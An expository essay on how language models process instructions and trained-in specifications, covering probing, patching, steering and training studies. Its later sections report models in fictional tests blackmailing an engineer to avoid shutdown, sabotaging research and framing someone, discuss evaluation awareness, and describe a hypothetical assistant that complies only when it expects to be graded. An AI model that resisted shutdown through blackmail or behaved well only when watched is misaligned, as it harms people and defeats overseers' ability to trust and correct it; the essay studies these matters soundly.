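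Robots provide a more direct comparison between what a probe can read and what a system does. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) concerns models that control a robot from camera images and an instruction. Training the models to follow instructions let a linear probe read the instructed target from their processing of the image. The researchers then ran each instruction 20 times and counted successes. Success rates tended to rise more on instructions where the probe improved more, but the correlation was only 0.36, and one that strong would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

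### Patching

The other method, patching, changes the activations instead of just reading them.

1. We run the model on a prompt that contains the instruction and save the activations at some token.
2. We run it on a prompt that doesn't contain the instruction and note the answer.
3. We run the second prompt again, but overwrite some of its activations with the saved ones.
4. We see whether the answer moves towards what the instruction asked for.

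If it does, the model has used the information in the saved activations. The patch resembles the private's imitation of the sergeant, since the model may answer as if asked for an animal's colour when the prompt contains no such request.

But a patch shows only what effects a state can have. When the full instruction is in the prompt, the model might use the words directly and make little use of the state we copied. Removing that state while leaving the words in place would help test this.

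A changed answer is also limited evidence of what the edited state represents. Budding's example of tacit knowledge was an edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cites later work by Niu and colleagues, who found that such edits often fail to carry over to synonyms or to the inverse relation, such as from the city to the tower. So some edits may change one set of outputs without changing a common state on which all the related outputs depend.

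### The full stop at the end of the order

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, used patching to test whether models summarise an instruction before they reach the material it applies to. They studied OLMo-2 models from three successive stages of training. The base version is trained to predict text. The second is also trained on instructions paired with good responses (supervised instruction tuning), and the third is trained further on comparisons between better and worse responses. Each version comes in two sizes, one with about a billion adjustable numbers and one with seven billion.

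The researchers used eight tasks. Two use the same adjectives, but one asks for the comparative and the other for the antonym, so the right answer to "old" is "older" or "young" depending on the instruction. Another two use the same animals and ask either what colour the animal is or whether it can fly. The remaining four come from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, and involve interpreting metaphors, working out whether an indirect reply means yes or no, counting objects, and spotting sarcasm.

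The researchers saved the activations at the last token of the instruction, which was always a full stop or a colon. They then gave the model a prompt containing only a meaningless filler token and the query, and replaced the filler's activations in one or more layers with the saved ones. The model computed the saved activations before it reached the query, so they could carry information about the task but not about the particular animal or adjective.

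To measure the effect, they ranked every possible next token by its score and took the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. These are the largest average gains from patching one or two layers of the small models:

| Task | Base model | After instruction tuning | After further training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
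| Comparative | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Animal's colour | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Can it fly? | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The gains are modest. A gain of 0.17 could mean that the right answer moved from far down the list to sixth place every time, or that it reached first place in about one case in six. On the BIG-bench tasks, the small tuned models gained 0.01 or nothing by this measure, although the right answer's raw score rose in some cases. The researchers rely mainly on ranks because a patch can raise the scores of all tokens together.

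Bigoulaeva and colleagues stress that layers often have a larger effect together than separately. In the base model's flying task, patching layers 4 and 8 together gave the gain of 0.17. Patching any single layer gave a gain of at most about 0.05, so the two layers' separate gains add up to no more than about 0.1. Testing one component at a time, as is usual, would have underestimated the effect of both layers.

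They report that this effect is statistically significant in every model and task, but their detailed results are less uniform. In the tuned small model's antonym task, patching layer 3 alone gave 0.14, and no pair of layers did better. Some of the significance tests also include "pairs" that consist of one layer twice, which provide no evidence about combinations. It seems safer to say that layers sometimes work together in this way.

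Where patching works, the state at the full stop is readable and also affects the output, since putting it into another prompt changes the answer. It also seems to meet Davies's requirement of a common cause, because the same instruction state improved the right answer's rank across different animals, such as "crow" and "canary". This is reasonable evidence of tacit representation, but a state that made all colour words more likely would also improve the rank of "black" after "crow". Such a state would be closer to a general tendency to produce colour words than to a record of a request for the animal's own colour.

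To show that the instruction is explicit, we would also want evidence that the model can use parts of the state separately. Cole could follow fifteen new orders because he understood the commands and the delays they were made of. The equivalent here would be to combine the part of one prompt's state that stands for "the animal's colour" with the part of another's that stands for "in French", and get a French colour word. The eight tasks used whole instructions, so they don't test this.

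### What instruction tuning adds

A linear probe could tell eight tasks apart with over 98% accuracy, even across 200 rewordings of each instruction. It did so in base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, so models evidently form distinct internal states for different instructions before they are trained to follow them. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that tuning lets these states select the processing that follows.

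Their evidence comes from tracing how information travels from the instruction to the answer in the small models. They recorded which attention heads, components that move information from one token to another, were on the routes that put the right answer among the top hundred tokens. The antonym and comparative tasks used nearly the same heads in the earliest layers, but the heads differed more in later layers. The researchers conclude that a shared mechanism builds the instruction state, which then determines which heads complete the task.

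The difference between base and tuned models is less clear. In layers 6 to 9, the overlap between the heads for the two tasks was 50% in the base model, 33% after instruction tuning and 29% after further training, which fits the idea that tuning makes the processing more selective. But when the researchers followed the two most important connections at each step instead of one, the overlap in layers 10 to 15 was 58% in the base model and at least 75% in the tuned ones. These figures also come from only one pair of tasks. And according to the patching results, the state at the full stop improved the right answer's rank in the small base model at least as much as in the tuned versions, so the base model was already making some use of it. (Raw scores favour the researchers' view. In the tuned models, the best patches raised the right answer's score in all four paired tasks, but in the base model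 they did so only for colours.)

Any account of how a model processes an instruction may also be incomplete. *Probe with Participation Trophies* mentions work by Chen and colleagues, who found mechanisms in the same model that supported the same task but differed in structure and overlapped little. The heads that Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced may be one sufficient mechanism among several.

An older study supports the idea that much of the ability to follow instructions is present before tuning. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained base models on about a thousand good responses to instructions, with the instructions deleted. This training can teach a model what a good response looks like, but not which response goes with which instruction. A language model then judged the results against those of a model trained in the ordinary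 way, where a win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good. Training on responses alone raised the win rate of Llama-2-7B from 2.4% to 43.3%. A version of OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction examples in its earlier training, went from 4.7% to 43.7%.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment, which also left out the instructions, and reaches the same conclusion, that the models could process instructions even though their tuning included no examples of how to do so.

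Base models can evidently match responses to instructions to some extent. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a base model gives an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and 77.4% after instruction tuning, while guessing would give 50%. But a base model may give an even higher probability to text that isn't a response at all. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it might continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", because lists of requests are also common in its training data.

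A model can learn to follow instructions even without good examples of responses. A Llama model that Hewitt and colleagues trained only to write poems could still write recipes and biographies when a prompt asked for them, and it won 22.9% of comparisons. Training on chess games did not help. In another test, they left the model unchanged and adjusted its output with three handwritten rules, which made it steadily more likely to stop, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of fifteen words. The rules raised its win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%.

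This is a problem for the view that tuning gives a model something like respect for instructions, because none of the three rules mentions the instruction or varies with it. A base model seems closer to Evans, who understood the sergeant's orders but used them only to predict what Cole would do. Training taught it to use instructions to predict the text that comes next. With the rules in place, the same predictions more often take the form of an answer. The answer still depends on the instruction, so the adjusted model does better on Ryle's test than the base model, even though its inner states at the end of the prompt are exactly the same.

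The rules won only a quarter of the comparisons, which is too few to conclude that ordinary tuning changes only the output. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports that tuning changes how models process repeated information. It also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that tuning adjusts attention heads to pick up relationships relevant to instructions.

### Two orders at once

Many prompts contain instructions from both a developer and a user. The developer writes a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message and which is supposed to take precedence. Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave models conflicting system and user instructions, such as a system prompt asking for JSON and a user asking for plain English, and then swapped the two. The share of conflict trials in which a model followed the system instruction ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the most compliant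 model.

A model might favour one instruction because of its position rather than its source. The researchers therefore also put both instructions in the user's message and measured how often the model followed the first one. Subtracting this rate from the rate at which the model followed the system prompt gives a measure much like our dependence score, except that the source of the instruction changes instead of its content. Gemma-4-31B scored +45 percentage points, so the source mattered a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B scored −29, so it was less likely to follow an instruction from the developer than the same instruction at the start of the user's message.

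The researchers then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, and the best probes for two other models reached 0.95 and 0.93. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two outcomes, so a probe that always guessed "user" would score only 0.50, even though the user usually wins.

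These probes predict which of the two instructions the coming reply will satisfy. They were not trained to identify what the system prompt asked for, whether the prompt contained a conflict, or which source should take priority. Balp-Straffon and colleagues say that high accuracy was to be expected, because a model that produces both outcomes must differ internally between them. Similarly, a doctor who measured the tension in a recruit's arms could predict whether he was about to fix his bayonet or shoulder his rifle, but this wouldn't show that the recruit had weighed two orders against each other.

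Part of the accuracy also comes from features of the prompt that require no access to the model. A classifier given only the pair of instructions, their order, and the style of wording reached 0.80. The researchers treat the remaining 17 points as unexplained by surface features. But a better classifier might narrow the gap, because this one didn't have data on which of the 50 questions the model was answering and couldn't learn that a style of wording mattered more for some instructions than for others.

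The researchers conclude that the internal process can be "readable even when it loses at the output layer". That seems to misdescribe the result, because the probe predicts which instruction Llama will follow. When Llama is about to follow the user, an accurate probe outputs "user". The study therefore doesn't show that Llama still represents the system instruction while disobeying it. Llama may well do so, but a probe for the content of the losing instruction would be a better test.

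Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tried to change the outcome for four of the pairs by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model writes. Each trained probe defines a pattern, the direction in which the activations differ between the two outcomes. Adding the average of four such patterns, one from each pair, raised the rate of following the system prompt from 13% to 53%. Adding the pattern that separated the outcomes best raised it only to 16%, and caused refusals and repetition. This shows that what a researcher can read from a model is not always what the model uses.

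The successful pattern is good evidence of a state that affects which instruction takes priority, although it worked in only six of the eight combinations of pair and direction. It is less clear that the steered model was following the developer's instruction. In one example, the system prompt asked for the present tense and the user asked for the past. The steered model wrote in the future tense, which followed neither instruction, but the automatic check counted this as obeying the system prompt because there were no past-tense verbs.

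### Thinking about aquariums

Someone can order a hidden act, even if, as Ryle argued, obeying an order doesn't require a hidden act of thinking about the order. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked models to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other trials, he told them not to think about the word. He had already found a pattern of activations that represented the word, and he measured how strongly it appeared as the model wrote.

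The pattern was stronger when the model was told to think about aquariums than when it was told not to, but even then it stayed above its normal level, much as people struggle not to think of an elephant when asked not to. The basic result held for all the models Lindsey tested, which were versions of Anthropic's Claude. He got similar results when he promised the model a reward for thinking about the word instead of ordering it to.

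Both instructions mention aquariums, so the mention alone can't explain why the model's inner state differs between them. That state depends on what the instruction says to do with the word, even though the instruction doesn't ask for any change in the sentence. The model's internal processing therefore depends on the instruction, as its visible behaviour does.

But Lindsey measured a representation of aquariums, not of the instruction to think about them. Some other state must make the pattern stronger or weaker, and this experiment doesn't identify it. Lindsey says his results are compatible with many mechanisms, including quite simple ones. For instance, the words "think about" might cause later tokens to draw more information from the word that follows. By the grades we have been using, the word is readable and varies with the instruction, while the instruction itself could be tacit or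 could affect the pattern through several unrelated connections. If patching in activations from the end of "don't think about" weakened the pattern for any word in any prompt, that would suggest a single state for this part of the instruction.

### One mechanism or several?

These experiments mostly concern particular instructions. Whether models also have a general mechanism for following instructions is a separate question, like whether a common cause explains why Cole obeys all of the sergeant's orders.

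Some of the evidence supports a general mechanism. Models that learned to write only poems could then carry out very different requests, and the antonym and comparative tasks shared most of their early attention heads. Telling gpt-oss-20b that its system prompt had absolute priority raised its compliance by 27 percentage points across the conflict trials, but the same wording had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The gpt-oss-20b result may reflect a general change in which instructions the model follows, although an average could hide large effects on a few instructions and none on the rest.

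Other evidence points to several mechanisms. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on one kind of conflict, such as formatting, and tested them on other kinds. In Qwen2.5-7B, balanced accuracy fell from an average of 0.68 within a category to 0.50 across categories, which is no better than guessing. In gpt-oss-20b it fell from 0.65 to 0.56. If a single inner signal determined which source the model followed, a probe that had found it for formatting should also have worked for tone. Their successful steering pattern doesn't show whether there is one mechanism or several, because they tested it on the same four pairs they had built it from.

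Probes for truth have a similar problem. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that classifiers trained to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is correct often fail on a new kind of task, and that classifiers for different tasks rely on largely different features. A probe labeled "truth" or "follows the system prompt" may therefore detect something much narrower than its label suggests.

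However, a probe's failure to transfer does not show that a model lacks a general signal. A probe uses whatever distinguishes its training examples, so it may pick up signs specific to formatting and miss a general signal that is also present. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that processing was partly shared, with similar heads in the early layers and different ones later. Cole likewise listens to every order in much the same way but uses different muscles to slope arms and to turn about.

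## Specifications instilled by training

Developers also want their models to behave in certain ways when no prompt asks them to. They set out this behaviour in a specification and try to instil it by training. When a user asks about a headache, the prompt doesn't include the specification, so if the answer matches it, something in training must be responsible. The model is a little like Cole on Thursday evening, three days after the sergeant's order, except that Cole heard his order, while the model's training data may never have included the specification.

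### Routes from a document to behaviour

Suppose a shop's specification says that its assistant must pass any refund above £100 to a manager. A developer could instil this in three ways:

- Train on compliant outputs. The developer collects conversations in which an assistant handled refunds correctly, and adjusts the model to make the same replies more probable.
- Reward compliance. The model writes its own replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable.
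- Train on the text. The model reads the specification, or documents about it, and learns to predict their words as it learned to predict other text.

A model trained only on outputs or rewards need never read the sentence about £100.

In practice, developers combine these methods. Anthropic calls its specification for Claude models a constitution and uses Claude to turn it into training data. Some of the data helps a model learn and understand the constitution. The rest includes conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. A model can imitate the responses, and the rankings can provide rewards.

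OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches models the text of safety specifications and trains them to reason about it before they answer. Such a model can write out the relevant policy and then act on it, almost as if the instruction were in its prompt. This is compatible with Ryle's view, since he denied only that people must always consult a rule before they act.

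The two companies also write for different readers. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's general specification is "an interface, not an implementation", and its primary audience is human. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* has Claude as its primary audience. The Model Spec is closer to Sellars's rule about chimes, which guides the clockmaker, and the constitution is closer to a letter to the clock. (The contrast is not complete, because OpenAI also teaches some models the text of its safety rules.)

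### Are imitation-trained models mimics?

A model trained on compliant outputs learns to produce similar ones, which sounds like Ryle's mimic. It can also learn a different rule from the one intended. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers wanted a Gemini model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, so they generated examples in which it did. Each example was reasonable by itself, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The examples were consistent with the simpler rule of always asking as well as the intended one.

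The model also reproduced mannerisms from the training examples. Many of the examples opened by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user, and 52% of the trained model's answers did too. When the researchers removed those examples and trained again, the share fell to 41%.

However, Ryle's mimic has someone to copy, while a trained model has no one to copy when it answers and must rely on what it has learned. That could be a collection of habits or the rule that produced the examples. Suppose Dunn, who copies Cole without understanding the orders, took home recordings of a thousand drills and had to reproduce Cole's movements from the sound alone. His easiest method might well be to learn what the orders mean. So learning by imitation doesn't settle whether a model is a mimic now.

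Similarly, a model that earns high rewards may have learned the rule the scorer had in mind, or some other rule that earns the same rewards.

### What the text adds

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compares several kinds of training meant to reduce misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas from the company's earlier tests. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The study reports that Claude Sonnet 4 at first misbehaved in 22% of trials on average across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%.

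Next, they generated examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethics and values when explaining its actions. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of examples, so the difference came from what it said about its choice. This is still training on outputs, but the outputs include some of the specification's reasons as well as the behaviour it requires.

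Training on scenarios close to the test also generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which learned from such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on a small set of conversations in which the assistant advises a user who has an ethical dilemma worked better. It improved results on the original tests as much as a set of temptation scenarios 28 times as large, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment.

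Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AI characters who behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

This result shows that text can change behaviour without examples of the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model treats the text as an instruction. Some of the documents described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, while others described what Claude tends to be like. The latter are forecasts, and stories in which an AI is kind are in effect forecasts too. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on expectations about AI systems that it learned from text, and that the stories improve these expectations. To separate the effect of stating what Anthropic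 wants from the effect of forecasting what Claude does, we could train one model on documents saying that Anthropic wants a certain behaviour but Claude models rarely show it, and another on documents saying that Claude models usually show it but nobody asked them to.

A model can also learn what a specification says without acting on it. The Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing traits they wanted it to have. This helped the model name the traits when asked about important values, much more than example conversations did, but the early versions didn't reliably show those traits in conversation. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, knowledge and behaviour mostly improved together, but the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. A model might therefore learn what a specification requires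 of Claude without applying it to itself.

### Five banned ingredients

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar, without ever telling it that these ingredients were banned.

For the imitation version, the model wrote recipes for 900 dishes. A program replaced each banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, such as olive oil for butter, and the model trained on the altered recipes. For the reward version, the model wrote eight recipes for each of 300 dishes. A recipe's score was the fraction of the five banned ingredients it left out, and training favoured recipes that scored above the average for their dish. Agarwal then asked four questions about each of 100 new dishes. The last column of the results is for a different reward, which Agarwal designed to fix a problem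 with the first.

| Question, and what counted | Before training | Imitation | Reward | Context-dependent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would you put in it? (none of the five listed) | 4% | 90% | 92% | 3% |
| What would a professional chef use? (at least one of the five listed) | 93% | 36% | 14% | 91% |
| What would a chef use that you would avoid? (average number named, out of five) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
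| You have been trained to avoid certain ingredients. Which ones? (at least one named) | 65% | 19% | 19% | 65% |

Both methods taught the model to comply, but afterwards it was less likely to name what it avoided. Across 100 dishes, it named banned ingredients 48 times before training, 16 after training by imitation, and 7 after training with the reward. Agarwal concludes that training weakened the model's existing ability to report constraints.

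The fall from 48 to 16 doesn't seem to be a loss of self-knowledge. Before training, the model had no ban to report and put at least one of the five ingredients in 96% of its lists, so it was wrong about itself when it named garlic as something it would avoid. The maximum of five is misleading, since few traditional dishes contain all five ingredients. The figures do show that a model can learn to comply with a ban and still hardly ever state it.

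The question about the chef helps explain why. Someone banned only from using butter could still say that a French chef uses it, while a ban on mentioning butter would rule that out. A model that writes recipes uses an ingredient by mentioning it, so the training fitted both bans equally well. After training, the model usually left the five ingredients out of the chef's list too, so it had learned something closer to "don't mention". It could hardly list the ingredients it avoids without mentioning them.

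Imitation preserved more reporting than the reward did. Agarwal had expected the opposite, because the model has to infer what earns the reward. Agarwal's explanation is that the imitation examples were full recipes, which contained plenty of other culinary knowledge, whereas the reward depended only on the absence of five ingredients.

The context-dependent reward was meant to teach the model the difference between using and mentioning. It rewarded the model for leaving the ingredients out when a prompt asked what the model itself would use, and for including them when a prompt asked what a chef would use. When one score rose during training, the other tended to fall, and neither settled at a high level. The model ended up including the ingredients in almost every answer, which is why it named more of them than any other version when asked what it would avoid. Agarwal suggests that the model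 needed an internal feature for whether it was speaking as itself, and that this reward failed to produce one.

Agarwal also added 20 examples to the imitation data in which the model listed all five banned ingredients. The average number of banned ingredients it named stayed at 0.16, and compliance fell from 90% to 78%. Perhaps 20 examples were too few to have an effect alongside 900 recipes.

Finally, Agarwal trained probes to predict which of the five ingredients would be missing from a recipe, using the model's activations from before it wrote the recipe. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. The whole gain came from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies a lot between cuisines. Agarwal points out that the gain may only reflect the type of dish, since a Scandinavian salmon dish doesn't call for soy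 sauce. Asking the model what it would personally use predicted its recipes better, with 87.8% accuracy. Agarwal concludes that the model has access to its constraints but fails to list them on request.

The recipes used to test the probe cast doubt on this conclusion. Garlic was missing from only 19% of them, so at most 19% could have been free of all five ingredients. The models trained by imitation or the simple reward produced such recipes over 90% of the time, so the test recipes must have come from a model that wasn't complying. If so, neither the probe's 6.4 points nor the 87.8% is much evidence of what a compliant model knows about its ban.

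The study has other limits, most of which Agarwal acknowledges. It covers one small model, five ingredients and 100 test dishes, with one wording for each question. A program checked the answers by matching text. The context-dependent reward had only two comparable runs, and the probe had one. A ban on garlic is also much simpler than a safety policy.

### Models that describe what they learned

Other models can describe behaviour they acquired only through training. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models could do this without being trained to describe themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used three tasks from that study. In one, a model learned to prefer risky gambles to smaller, certain rewards, and the researchers then asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. In another,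 a model learned to write insecure code. In the third, models learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a secret word.

With a very small adjustment to a single layer, the gambling model described itself correctly every time and the coding model did so 85% of the time. In the word game, the rates were 66% for one secret word and 56% for another. The researchers got similar rates without the adjustment by adding one fixed pattern to the original model's activations. The patterns for gambling and code were unrelated, and the pattern for one task produced correct descriptions in the other only 10% to 22% of the time.

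This could mean that one inner state causes both the behaviour and the report, as Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires. But a pattern that simply made risk-related words more likely would also lead a model to answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, even if the model had detected nothing about itself.

An experiment with invented words better tests whether such reports are accurate. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They adjusted only the list of numbers that stands for the word, until "Give me a ___ answer" produced, for example, long answers or flattering ones. They never gave the model a definition, but when they asked it for synonyms of the word for long answers, its suggestions included "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy".

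Then they replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's own description of it, which should have had the same effect if it was accurate. On average over seven words, the new word moved answers 92% of the way from the model's normal behaviour to the behaviour in the examples. A long description moved them 83%, and the first synonym only 25%.

The researchers changed only the numbers for the new word, so those numbers must be responsible for both the behaviour and the description, which is good evidence of a common cause. The word still appears in the prompt, though, so this case lies between an instilled specification and an ordinary instruction. Some of the descriptions were accurate in a way no human reader would have guessed. For example, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers, and asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average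 reply from about 43 sentences to 16.

These results don't contradict Agarwal's. Agarwal's reward penalised the words that a report of the ban would contain, whereas nobody had trained the gambling model to avoid the word "risk". The questions also differed in difficulty, since choosing between "risk" and "safety" is easier than listing five ingredients unprompted. It would be useful to ask Agarwal's compliant models a yes-or-no question about whether they cook with garlic.

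### Habit, Rule and Forecaster

Suppose the shop has three assistants, called Habit, Rule and Forecaster. Each has handled the same 500 refund requests. Their answers were identical and all complied with the £100 limit.

Habit has learned that refunds for televisions and sofas go to the manager and refunds for books and kettles don't. In all 500 requests, this happened to give the right result. Rule has an inner state that stands for the limit, and compares each price with it. Forecaster works out which answer an assessor would mark as correct, and gives that answer. Here is what we would expect from five kinds of test:

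| Test | Habit | Rule | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| New case: a £40 television | Sends it to the manager | Refunds it | Refunds it |
| Amended limit of £150, but the assessors still use £100: a £120 sofa | Sends it to the manager | Refunds it | Sends it to the manager |
| Asking what its rule is | May say £100 | May say £100 | Says £100 |
| Changing an inner state that stands for the limit | Has no such state | Changes its answers for all goods | May also change its answers for all goods |
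| No one will check: a £300 sofa | Sends it to the manager | Sends it to the manager | Could do anything |

The cheap television exposes Habit, but new cases help only if they differ from the old ones in the right way, and someone has to think of them. If Habit had learned the usual price of every model of television, it might go undetected for years. No number of new cases can expose Forecaster as long as the assessors mark its answers accurately.

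Amending the specification can separate Rule from Forecaster if the assistant learns that the assessors are using an old copy. But if we put the new limit in the prompt, Habit may comply too, because most models are good at following prompts, and we will have learned nothing about what training instilled. We could instead retrain the assistants on a few conversations in which an assistant refunds a £120 lamp, and then ask about a £120 sofa. This is like telling Evans's two speakers something new about one sentence and seeing whether they revise the others. Habit should learn only about lamps, while Rule should refund the sofa as well, unless it has merely learned an exception for lamps. An assistant that represents the limit can therefore fail this test, because the retraining may not have changed the state that represents it.

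Asking the system is the easiest test to run and the easiest to pass for the wrong reason. Habit may have read the policy without using it, like the Gemini models that could name traits they didn't show. Rule may be unable to put its limit into words. Forecaster will say whatever an assessor hopes to hear. Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, compares this to clinical work with sexual offenders, some of whom recite the vocabulary of their treatment perfectly but don't change their behaviour. Fukui tried to measure deeper processing in four models by counting phrases such as "from her perspective" in their writing. The counts are exploratory, and the ethical instructions were in the prompt rather than instilled by training. A model could also earn a high count by reciting suitable phrases, so the measure can't reliably distinguish recitation from deeper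 processing.

A better test is to ask an assistant what it would do in a particular case and then give it the case. If Habit says that it would refund a £40 television and then sends the customer to the manager, its answer didn't come from whatever controls its behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that a model can learn to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same data can predict it, and that the first model's predictions change when researchers change its behaviour. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic also asks the model to try to predict its own behaviour accurately. But Forecaster would do well on this test too, as long as it expected someone to compare its predictions with its answers.

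Intervening on internal states is the most direct way to test for representation. If we found the state that stands for £100 and changed it to stand for £150, Rule's answers about every kind of goods should change and the rest of its behaviour should stay the same. But Forecaster also needs the limit to predict the assessors. To tell it from Rule, we would have to find a second state, for what the assessors want or whether they are watching, and see whether changing it affected refunds. Researchers may not find these states, or may find one mechanism and miss another that does the same job, so a failed search is weak evidence that an assistant has no rule.

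### When nobody seems to be checking

The last row of the table is the most direct test for Forecaster, but it works only if Forecaster believes that nobody will check. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness, and recent models have a good deal of it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of published findings, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activations found the model considering that it might be in a test, whether or not it said so. The model may not have behaved differently as a result, but if a model can tell when it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

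Forecaster also has some basis in reality. Anthropic observed that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, although this seemed to have only modest effects on its behavior. A real model is probably a mixture, with habits in some areas, rules in others, and some sensitivity to who is grading.

Developers could study ordinary use instead of tests, since a model has less reason to suspect that it is being assessed during ordinary use. But most ordinary conversations are routine, and the rare situations that matter most may do harm the first time they come up. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being observed. If Forecaster thought somebody was checking, it would appear to follow this instruction too.

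Rule seems to follow the shop's specification, whereas Habit seems only to conform to it. Forecaster represents the limit at least as well as Rule does, but uses it to predict the assessors, as the impressionist in the squad used the sergeant's orders to predict Cole. If the assessors misread the policy, Forecaster would adopt their mistake and have nothing to correct. Forecaster follows the assessors' wishes, and conforms to the specification as long as they apply it correctly.

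### Is reliable output enough?

An assessor might reply that none of this matters to his job. The shop wants correct refunds, and each of the three assistants has given 500 out of 500. We don't examine human cashiers' brains to find out whether they represent the refund policy, and we trust many of them on less evidence. Methods for reading a model's internal states are also unreliable for now, while anyone can check a refund against a price.

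OpenAI assesses compliance with its own specification, the Model Spec, by grading models' replies. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations, each about a particular clause. A grading model reads the specification, the conversation and a note on what would count as compliance, then scores the tested model's reply. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The scores do not depend on why a model complied, but they are still useful for comparing models and finding clauses that they break.

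The best answer to the assessor is that passing his tests leaves open how the model will behave in situations he hasn't tested. Suppose a model passed all 596 tests. If the tests were a random sample of real use, we could be 95% confident that it would fail in no more than about 0.5% of conversations, which still allows for 5,000 failures in a million. But the tests aren't a random sample. Guo and Wolfe say that they focus on simple, everyday requests and don't reflect how often each kind of request occurs in practice. For a situation unlike any of the tests, the score alone gives no guarantee, and we need some idea of why the model passed. OpenAI says that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect score on the blackmail test was a poor guide to how it behaved in situations less like that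 test.

The assessor should test those situations too if he can. For a shop whose stock and prices rarely change, he may be able to cover nearly everything that matters, and then it would make little practical difference whether the shop had bought Habit or Rule. But a general-purpose model will meet requests that nobody has imagined, and some of the failures that matter most, such as sabotage, are ones nobody wants to discover by letting them happen. In those cases the assessor has to predict what the model will do from what it has done so far, and his prediction will depend on whether he thinks it works like Habit, Rule or Forecaster.
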